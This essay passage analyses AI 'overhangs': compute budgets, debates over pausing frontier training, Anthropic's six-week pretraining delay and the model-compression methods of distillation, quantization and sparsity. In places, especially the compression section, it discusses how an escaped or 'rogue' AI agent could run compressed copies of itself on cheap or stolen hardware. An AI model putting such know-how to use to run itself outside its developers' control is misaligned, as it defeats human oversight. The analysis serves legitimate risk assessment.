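Investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. Jones had treated $1 trillion as the upper extreme of spending on a single model, and doubted that markets could supply it. The current investment pays for the whole industry's hardware, most of which does not train frontier models. Jones's lower figure was $1 billion for one project. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly $1 billion a week.

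With budgets this large, the next jump is increasingly limited by how much hardware exists and who is already using it. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Between 12 and 16 million were running worldwide, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15. These five developers, the best equipped, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because both companies use the same kinds of chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

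If OpenAI had taken over every other AI chip in the world, it would have had seven to ten times as much hardware. The five developers together could have slightly more than doubled theirs. Jones had thought an increase by a factor of 100 to 1,000 was possible.

At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, all of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, over 10,000 times the training compute that Jones's figures imply for GPT-3. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would take about 170 days on that hardware. It would take 18 days on the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, if someone could connect them all and use them for nothing else.

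A developer can also scale up training within its own data centers, because it divides its hardware between large training runs, smaller experiments and paying customers. If the largest run uses a tenth of the hardware, the developer can make it ten times larger by stopping everything else. During the run, it would lose its revenue and the experiments that show how to train a model of that size. But this is the only part of the budget overhang that a company can use within days and without anyone's permission.

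OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and the share held by others, which they could expand into, is shrinking. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two companies start from 20 percent and quadruple their hardware every year while the world's total triples. At those rates, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they could scale up only as fast as factories make chips.

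### The argument against pausing

If hardware sets the limit, restricting training while chips keep improving would seem to recreate the gap that spending has been closing. If governments banned larger training runs for five years, developers could train models far larger than any before as soon as the ban ended, and capabilities would jump to roughly where they would have been without it. Safety researchers would have had five years with the old models and almost no time with the new ones. On this view, it might be better to keep scaling up training so that progress stays smooth.

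Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that reaching AGI soon would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang", which would leave more time to solve the safety problem. This applies Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning as advice to develop the software early, before a large stock of hardware is available to run it.

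The advice only works if the stock of hardware grows at a rate that the developer doesn't influence. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* pointed out that Altman was soon trying to expand that stock. In a later note under the LessWrong copy, its author added that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. Chips that now serve customers can later run copies of a better system, which weakens the possible defense that OpenAI builds up no idle surplus because it uses new chips as soon as they arrive.

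A broader reply appears on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. The page *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* grants that the smartest AI might at first need a large share of the world's computers. But that AI might then discover algorithms or chip designs that let a thousand faster AIs run on the same machines. There is plenty of room for such discoveries, since a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb. And if training takes more computing than running does, the training hardware can run many copies of the model once it is finished. Racing ahead prevents neither the discoveries nor the copying. The page also rejects the idea that people learn to build safe AI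 by facing smarter systems as quickly as possible, because alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) takes time that more frequent releases don't provide.

The point about training hardware is the strongest of these, given the 29,000 instances in the earlier example. A pause increases that number, but many instances could run even without one. The point about new algorithms is more speculative. It also applies to an AI developed after a pause, so it shows that racing doesn't protect against the risk, but not that pausing is safe.

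RobertM (2024), in *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, complained that people who raise overhangs often don't make clear what they are claiming. Some mean that the overhang would make a pause harmful on net, while others mean only that a pause would help less than it seems to. The first claim needs far more support, since its defenders have to show that a side effect of the pause outweighs the pause's benefits. RobertM thought people should doubt that claim by default and look at the particular proposal before changing their minds. Altman's sentence makes at most the weaker claim.

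### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, went through two collections of historical data for *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, one with 135 technologies and one with 21 case studies, and examined several hundred graphs. He was looking for a steady trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. To count, the pause had to have a cause outside the technology, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up had to come from an input that had kept improving, such as engines in the case of cars. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

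His answer was no, though the closest case was the land speed record. It rose steadily until the Second World War interrupted it in 1939, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, which private buyers could get after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause.

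The other candidates each failed at least one condition. Progress in optical cables followed almost exactly the right pattern, but the pause had a technical cause. Moving from the third generation to the fourth required three design changes at once, while most steps had required one. Progress in particle accelerators stalled and recovered for similar reasons. People drank less alcohol after American Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began. This does not suggest that years of better manufacturing had suddenly made alcohol cheap, though Heninger could find no usable price data.

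He suggested several reasons why jumps are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, or to give way to permanent rules. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and a conference the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back quickly. It can also slow improvement in the input itself. A ban on AI training would probably slow the improvement of chips, because AI is a major part of the market for GPUs, whereas racing cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

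A reader commenting at AI Impacts identified the survey's main weakness. Progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but progress in AI may depend mostly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper. The land speed record supports this objection, because a car's top speed depends heavily on engine power, and a burst of catching up did follow the interruption. The several hundred graphs are also weaker evidence than they seem, since few of the technologies in them can have had an interruption from outside, a better input at the end of it and no lasting restrictions. Heninger still considered an overhang plausible and bad, but he did not expect one by default.

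### What a jump would require

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which Stein-Perlman wrote earlier in 2023, sets out the conditions necessary for a cap on training to lead to a jump, rather than looking for precedents. The cap must end suddenly or somebody must evade it, and developers must then be able to largely catch up with where they would have been without it.

A cap can end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because a foreign rival has pulled ahead. Stein-Perlman therefore preferred a cap that rises gradually over one that ends on a fixed date.

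On catching up, he described two extremes. Either progress follows an underlying curve that developers rejoin as soon as they can, or it resumes at its old rate and the whole pause is lost. One can put both into a small formula. Let training computation normally grow by a factor G each year, let the pause last T years, and let c be the fraction of the missed growth that developers recover at once when it ends. Then

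jump at the end = G^(cT)

lasting delay = (1 − c) × T.

With fourfold annual growth and a two-year pause, full recovery (c = 1) brings a sixteenfold jump and no lasting delay. Half recovery brings a fourfold jump and a one-year delay, and no recovery brings no jump and a two-year delay. A larger jump therefore means a shorter lasting delay. Even with full recovery, a dangerous system that developers would have built during the pause can't arrive until the pause ends.

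Cheaper chips alone give a fairly low c. If price-performance rises 49 percent a year and developers return with the same budget, they can buy 1.49 times as much computing for each year of pause. The growth they missed was fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, they recover about 29 percent of that growth, or 19 percent at the older estimate of 30 percent a year. The rest would have to come from larger budgets, which Jones's experience suggests take time to arrange.

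Developers today are in a different position from those of 2020, though. If a rule stopped them from training larger models but let them go on serving customers, they would keep buying chips for that purpose and could switch those chips to training on the day the rule ended. In that case c for computation could come close to 1, but it would be lower if the rule also discouraged investment. This matters more than any historical analogy because the designers of a pause can choose whether it covers only training or also the buildup of hardware.

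A developer can have enough computing power for a large training run without being able to use it well. Stein-Perlman asked how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018, and thought that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress, because it brings in revenue, investors and talented staff and speeds up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so progress is less likely to recover fully afterwards.

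A reader of the same post argued that the more important overhang is in running models. GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on about eight. A cap on training that doesn't limit the supply of chips would widen this gap for any AI that escaped to other computers. The reader admitted that the gap might already be too large for widening it to matter.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

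Anthropic provided a small real example of a pause in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next Claude model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejected a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but wanted to slow it down. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. He called six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next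 frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that it is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to safety projects.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and chips for later stages of training. Another commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose such a deception.

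The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. In the formula above, two to three days out of 42 gives a c of about 0.93 to 0.95, very close to full recovery.

The result follows largely from how the group's model works. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a model in which AI reaches each milestone at a certain level of effective compute:

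effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency.

If researchers find a method that gets the same result with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. AI systems also speed up the research that produces such methods, and do so more as they improve. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires from the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, or from AI companies' revenue.

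A delay in pretraining doesn't affect most of this. Researchers keep running experiments and finding better methods, and the January run uses everything they have found. Anthropic loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks. Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks, so the estimate implies that research goes about 5 to 7 percent slower for that long.

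Hardware accounts for little of what Anthropic can catch up on. In six weeks, price-performance improves by about 5 percent at Epoch AI's rate, and a developer that quadruples its computing every year adds about 17 percent. The rest comes from accumulated knowledge of how to train models and any other training the company does in the meantime. That other training can make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

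The two to three days therefore follow from assuming that research continues and that one large run can absorb its results immediately, so they are not independent evidence that developers catch up. The delay will be longer if the January run needs weeks of extra debugging, or if transferring 100 people slows the search for better methods. The forecast also depends on milestones that nobody has reached. But the assumption that research continues is accurate in this case, since Anthropic postponed one run and did not close its laboratory, and it is hard to see how the lasting delay could approach six weeks.

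Slowing the research itself works better in such models. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence (ASI, AI far beyond human ability). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes that companies cap the share of their computing that goes into making AI more capable.

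| Measure | Modeled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
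| 15 percent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods gain more time than the postponed run because they recur, and each one makes researchers work with an older AI assistant. They still gain only months because the older assistant is just slightly worse. All the figures come from one group's model or its members' rough estimates and are very uncertain, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

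None of these measures avoids an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examined a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree not to train models that predict text better than a common limit. Research would continue under the limit, so unused methods would accumulate, and a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could advance very quickly. A cap on research computing creates a similar overhang in hardware, because a company can switch its chips from serving customers back to research. The three still favored Pachocki's limit. They argued that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and that this faster progress may never come if the limits last or developers lift them gradually.

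Whether limits last depends partly on rivals. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, which is a reason to expect pressure to end a longer pause all at once. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could hold back for longer than that, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage would let American developers catch up quickly if they fell behind, but it would also make the jump in training scale larger if they stopped holding back.

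## How a trained model is made smaller: distillation, quantization and sparsity

Compression, the third overhang on Branwen's list, reduces the hardware each instance needs. It can take effect sooner than cheaper chips or larger budgets because nobody has to make or buy a chip, and a developer can compress a finished model in hours or days.

### Why a trained model can shrink

One reason to train a large model and then compress it, even when a smaller model could do the same work, is that the large one can reach a given accuracy sooner. *Train Large, Then Compress* (Li, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to show this, using many sizes of RoBERTa, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. The larger versions took longer over each training step, but needed so many fewer steps that their total training time was shorter.

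The researchers then trained models of every size for the same million seconds, taught them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compressed them. For most memory budgets, a heavily compressed large model was more accurate than a lightly compressed small one. Compression also changed the weights of the large models less.

A large network has spare capacity that helps it learn faster, some of which it no longer needs after training. In 2020, compression brought modest gains. Accuracy fell severely below 4 bits per weight, and one of the best methods was to remove 30 to 40 percent of the weights and store the rest in 6 to 8 bits each. This makes a model roughly three to four times smaller than the full version stored at today's usual 16 bits.

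### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. For each possible next token i, a language model computes a score z(i), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T).

Ordinary training uses only the token that came next, but a teacher's probabilities contain more information, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explained in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. An image classifier shown a BMW may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" but a far smaller one to "carrot". A student that learns these ratios picks up some of the teacher's way of generalizing.

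A higher temperature makes the small probabilities large enough to affect training. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 95, 4.7 and 0.2 percent at T = 1. At T = 3 they are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The student minimizes

loss = (1 − λ) × H(true token, student at T = 1) + λ × T² × H(teacher at T, student at T),

where H(p, q) = −Σ p(i) × log q(i) is the cross-entropy. For a given p, it is smallest when q matches p exactly. The number λ sets how much the teacher counts compared with the real text, and the factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

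Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single number in that network, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set.

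An outsider can see the text a commercial model produces, but usually not its full probabilities. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) describes a form of distillation, first meant for machine translation, that needs only the text. A trained teacher generates an output for each input in the training set, and the student is trained on those outputs as if they were ordinary text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used text in this way to distill R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers). According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company took six existing open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen and Llama families and trained them on 800,000 samples that R1 had produced. It did not also train these students with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt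 in a mathematics competition (AIME), an easier mathematics test (MATH-500), a graduate-level science test (GPQA) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
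| Qwen student | 32 billion | 64 GB | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 28 GB | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 16 GB | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 14 GB | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

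The 32-billion-parameter student scores within ten points of R1 on every test and uses about a twentieth of the memory. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of that size directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but it reached only 47.0 on AIME. Training on R1's text therefore gave the student abilities that the other model did not gain from reinforcement learning.

The students save much less arithmetic than memory. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, while the students use all of theirs, so the 32-billion-parameter student needs just 14 percent less arithmetic per token. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth as much as R1 but scores 24 points lower on AIME. The smallest student beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but its 33.8 percent on GPQA is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

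Distilling into an existing model takes little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1. By the training formula, training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about three days on one server with eight H100s. But other companies had already pretrained the Qwen and Llama models at great expense, and distillation would take far more compute without such a model to start from.

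These scores may also overstate how well distillation works, since developers can choose training text that suits the tests. Epoch AI found patchy evidence on broader abilities. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, which is probably several times smaller, only about 56 percent of the time, but OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse when a task requires recalling many facts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold if the student has to keep a wide range of abilities, and by more if it only needs a few. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

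### When a better teacher stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation from scratch, with no pretrained student. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting text, and found that one formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1 percent:

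L(student) = L(teacher) + M × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L(teacher)^(−c0) × [1 + (L(teacher) / (d1 × L(alone)))^(1/f1)]^(−c1 × f1).

N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L(alone) is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training with the same N and D. The other letters are positive constants the researchers fitted to their results. The formula omits the teacher's size because only the teacher's loss matters.

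The last factor in the first line shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited resources would match its teacher. M grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At first the student still improves, because L(teacher) falls faster than the other term rises. Past a certain point, which depends on how well the student could have learned alone, a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

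Distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and computing, ordinary training does at least as well. Somebody who needs only one small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly.

Whoever has just built a powerful new AI automatically meets the second condition. But if that AI is far ahead of anything a small model could learn alone, the capacity gap limits how much of its ability a small student can learn. Using a weaker teacher avoids the gap, but the student then imitates a weaker model. The formula comes from text prediction with fairly small models, so it is uncertain where this limit lies for reasoning models like R1.

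### Quantization

Quantization keeps the network as it is and stores each weight less precisely. The simplest method takes a group of weights, places 2^b evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest level:

step = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

stored number = round((weight − smallest) / step)

restored weight = smallest + step × stored number.

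Quantization rounds each weight in a model to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, which for the weights −0.80, −0.12, 0.04 and 0.70 are 0.1 apart. The computer stores the level numbers 0, 7, 8 and 15, and the restored weights are −0.80, −0.10, 0.00 and 0.70. With 2 bits there are four levels, 0.5 apart, and the restored weights are −0.80, −0.30, 0.20 and 0.70. This widens the gap between the two middle weights from 0.16 to 0.50.

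One extreme weight can cause the same rounding errors at 4 bits. If the last weight is 6.70 instead of 0.70, the levels are again 0.5 apart, and the middle weights become −0.30 and 0.20. Engineers therefore split the weights into small groups, each with its own scale, so that an extreme value affects only the weights in its group. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers. That adds half a bit per weight, so a 4-bit model takes up about 4.5 bits per weight.

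The table below shows how much memory the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would need, not counting the scales. The last column gives the number of instances, each with 10,000 tokens of context, that fit on a server with eight H100s.

| Bits per weight | Weights | H100s needed to hold them | Instances per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 GB | 3 | 134 |
| 8 | 100 GB | 2 | 164 |
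| 4 | 50 GB | 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 25 GB | 1 | 187 |

Cutting the weights from 4 bits to 2 hardly helps a data center, where most of the memory holds key-value caches. It helps a small machine far more. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold the 2-bit weights and two instances, but not the 4-bit weights.

Engineers can quantize the caches too. Storing each cached value in 4 bits instead of 16 makes a cache four times smaller. If the weights are also stored in 4 bits, the server can hold about 720 instances. If each instance writes ten tokens a second, together they use less than half of the server's realistic arithmetic speed, so memory is still the tighter limit. In a data center, compressing the caches therefore matters far more than compressing the weights.

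In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how quantization affected the scores of the distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, a model that got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, on mathematics, science and programming. With the best methods, 4-bit weights or 4-bit caches lowered scores by about a point or less, though somewhat more in the smallest models. Three-bit weights were risky, lowering the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by at least 10 points, compared with 1.4 at 4 bits. Quantization lowered the distilled models' scores less than QwQ's.

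Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't by itself reduce the arithmetic, because the chip usually converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying. Newer chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers directly, two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones. But the chip must then round the intermediate results as well as the weights, which reduces accuracy more than rounding the weights alone. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, report that a 49-billion-parameter Nvidia model fell from 46.0 to 32.3 on AIME 2025. They then trained the 4-bit version to match the original's probabilities, which brought the score back to 45.6 after about 0.3 billion tokens.

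### Whether longer training makes models harder to compress

A model that has learned more may have less spare precision to give up. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and quantized them afterwards. The loss from quantization followed

added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/k),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits, and C, a, b and k positive constants. The exponents a and b are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the bits decrease. For a fixed model size there is even a point beyond which further training makes the quantized model worse. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to (the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 saw about 2,000 tokens per parameter), so this would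 mean that the compression overhang is shrinking.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) disputes that training on more data is what increases the error from quantization. The researchers quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the error stayed fairly constant through most of 11 trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers reduced the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights at each step, as they do towards the end of training. In the researchers' own experiments, small models trained on 10 billion and on 100 billion tokens had similar errors once the learning rate had fallen.

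The second study covers models much closer to those in use, so its explanation is probably better. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining hardly affected the loss at 4 bits. But developers almost always lower the learning rate before they release a model, so finished models are still harder to quantize than unfinished ones. Developers can reduce the problem by using a different learning-rate schedule or averaging the weights of several versions, which gives them some influence over how easily others can compress a model.

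### Sparsity

Two kinds of sparsity save different things. Pruning removes weights permanently. Li and colleagues' method sets the 15 percent of weights nearest zero to exactly zero, trains the model briefly to recover, and repeats. Pruning saves less memory than the share of removed weights suggests, because the computer has to record which weights are left. When half are removed, that record takes about one bit per original weight, so a 4-bit model's memory falls by a quarter. Ordinary chips also gain little speed from scattered zeros.

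A mixture-of-experts model keeps all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token and weights their outputs:

output(x) = Σ g(k, x) × f(k, x), summed over the selected experts k,

where f is the expert's output and g the weight that the router gives it. Kimi K2, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 384 such experts per layer and selects eight for each token. It has about 1,026 billion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. It therefore needs a thirty-second of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of its size but just as much memory, because the next token may require any of the experts.

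This trade-off works well in a data center, where hundreds of instances share one set of weights. On cheap hardware, a single instance needs memory for all the weights. At 4 bits, Kimi K2's weights take up 513 gigabytes, which fits on a server with eight H100s but is far too much for a gaming card, unless somebody splits the model across many machines. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, also at 4 bits, needs about the same arithmetic per token but only 16 gigabytes.

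Mixture-of-experts models have one advantage on a machine with plenty of slow memory, because each token uses only a fraction of the weights. A computer has to read every weight a token uses in order to write it, and this usually limits the speed of a single instance. A machine that holds all of Kimi K2 and reads 100 gigabytes a second has to read about 16 gigabytes per token, so it can write at most six tokens a second. An ordinary model of the same total size would take more than five seconds per token on that machine. An old server full of ordinary memory may therefore be more useful to a rogue agent than a fast graphics card with little memory.

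One can also prune whole experts. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, ranked experts by how much they contribute when the router selects them:

score of expert k = average of g(k, x) × size of f(k, x), over the tokens x for which the router selects k.

Averaging only over those tokens protects experts that the router rarely selects but that contribute a great deal when it does. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the experts from two large models without retraining them. Kimi K2's average on two programming tests fell from 63.1 to 62.4 percent, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 55.4 to 57.6. But its average on multiple-choice tests fell from 78.0 to 64.3, and its score for using software tools over several turns of a conversation fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

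The result also depends heavily on the text used to measure the scores. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of programming examples, programming accuracy collapsed, falling to zero in some models. The pruned model is therefore closer to a specialized model than to a smaller version of the original.

### Which savings multiply

Quantization and pruning combine well because quantization reduces the bits per weight and pruning reduces the number of weights. In *Compression Scaling Laws*, Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025) measured what fraction of a normal parameter a compressed one is worth, using models that were compressed throughout training. A 4-bit weight was worth 0.92 of a 16-bit one, a 2-bit weight 0.70 and a 1-bit weight 0.47. With half of all weights set to zero, each original parameter was worth 0.87, and with three quarters set to zero, 0.62.

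Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) found in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* that these values multiply when the methods are combined. A 4-bit model with half its weights at zero should perform like a normal model with about 80 percent as many parameters (0.92 × 0.87). The test models had at most 200 million parameters and were trained in compressed form. A model compressed after training has had no chance to adapt and would probably lose more.

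The savings from distillation and quantization also multiply, at least down to 4 bits. R1's weights take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits. The 32-billion-parameter student takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the two steps together save a factor of 84 and make the model small enough for a good gaming card. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of combination and found little loss from quantization.

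| Method | Memory for weights | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Falls with the student's total size | Falls with the student's active parameters |
| 4-bit weights | A quarter of the 16-bit size | Same, unless the chip also multiplies in 4 bits |
| Pruning single weights | Falls, minus the record of what is left | Falls only on chips that can skip zeros |
| Pruning half the experts | About half | Same, because the router selects as many as before |
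| Mixture of experts | Same as an ordinary model of equal total size | Falls to the active share |

The savings from two methods overlap when both use up the same spare capacity. A small student model has less spare capacity than a large model, and both Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that small models lose more performance at low precision. Distilling a mixture-of-experts model into an ordinary one also gives up the arithmetic that the mixture saved, which is why R1's 32-billion-parameter student needs almost as much arithmetic as R1. Multiplying the best published figures for each method would therefore greatly overestimate the total saving.

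### What a compressed model loses first

A compressed model seems to lose its knowledge of many separate facts early. *GEMQ* (2026) reports scores for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, at 2 bits per expert weight. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense with two possible answers per question, the model fell from 80.1 to 76.6 percent. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four possible answers per question, it fell from 54.9 to 28.6 percent. It kept 88 percent of its advantage over guessing on PIQA but only 12 percent on MMLU. MMLU also requires more reasoning than PIQA, so lost knowledge may not fully explain the difference.

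Larger models keep more of their accuracy when quantized. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives results for Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters. Quantizing the model to 3 bits shrinks it from 96.8 gigabytes to 19.3 and lowers its average score on eight tests only from 72.7 to 70.9. At 2 bits it is 13.1 gigabytes, and the average falls to 58.7, or to 62.6 if the more sensitive experts get more bits. Even with that uneven allocation, its MMLU score drops from 67.9 to 50.3.

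Methods for 2-bit quantization are still improving. *RTAQ* (November 2026) beat the best earlier method by 1.4 to 2.7 points on three mixture-of-experts models with 30 to 80 billion parameters, and its quantized models wrote answers of nearly the same length as the originals did. Such methods can make a 2-bit model worth running on a machine without enough memory for a larger version, though it shouldn't be expected to match the original model.

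Quantization reduces accuracy more on hard and long tasks than on easy ones. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the loss was up to four times as large on AIME problems as on primary-school arithmetic. Some of this loss is in reliability more than in ability. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52 percent of the wrong answers it examined from quantized reasoning models, the model had produced the right answer along the way and then moved on to another. Quantization most affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models use to change course.

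Liu and colleagues found that models wrote longer outputs only when aggressively quantized, and this happened mostly in small models. Longer outputs offset part of the computing saved by quantization, since a model that writes twice as many tokens per task needs twice the computing.

Small losses in reliability also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes would finish 61 percent of 100-step tasks. If compression lowered its success rate per step to 99 percent, it would finish 37 percent. A test with short questions would hardly show the difference, yet the compressed agent would complete about 40 percent fewer tasks in the same number of attempts. The loss is smaller for agents that can correct their mistakes.

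### A distilled copy is a new model

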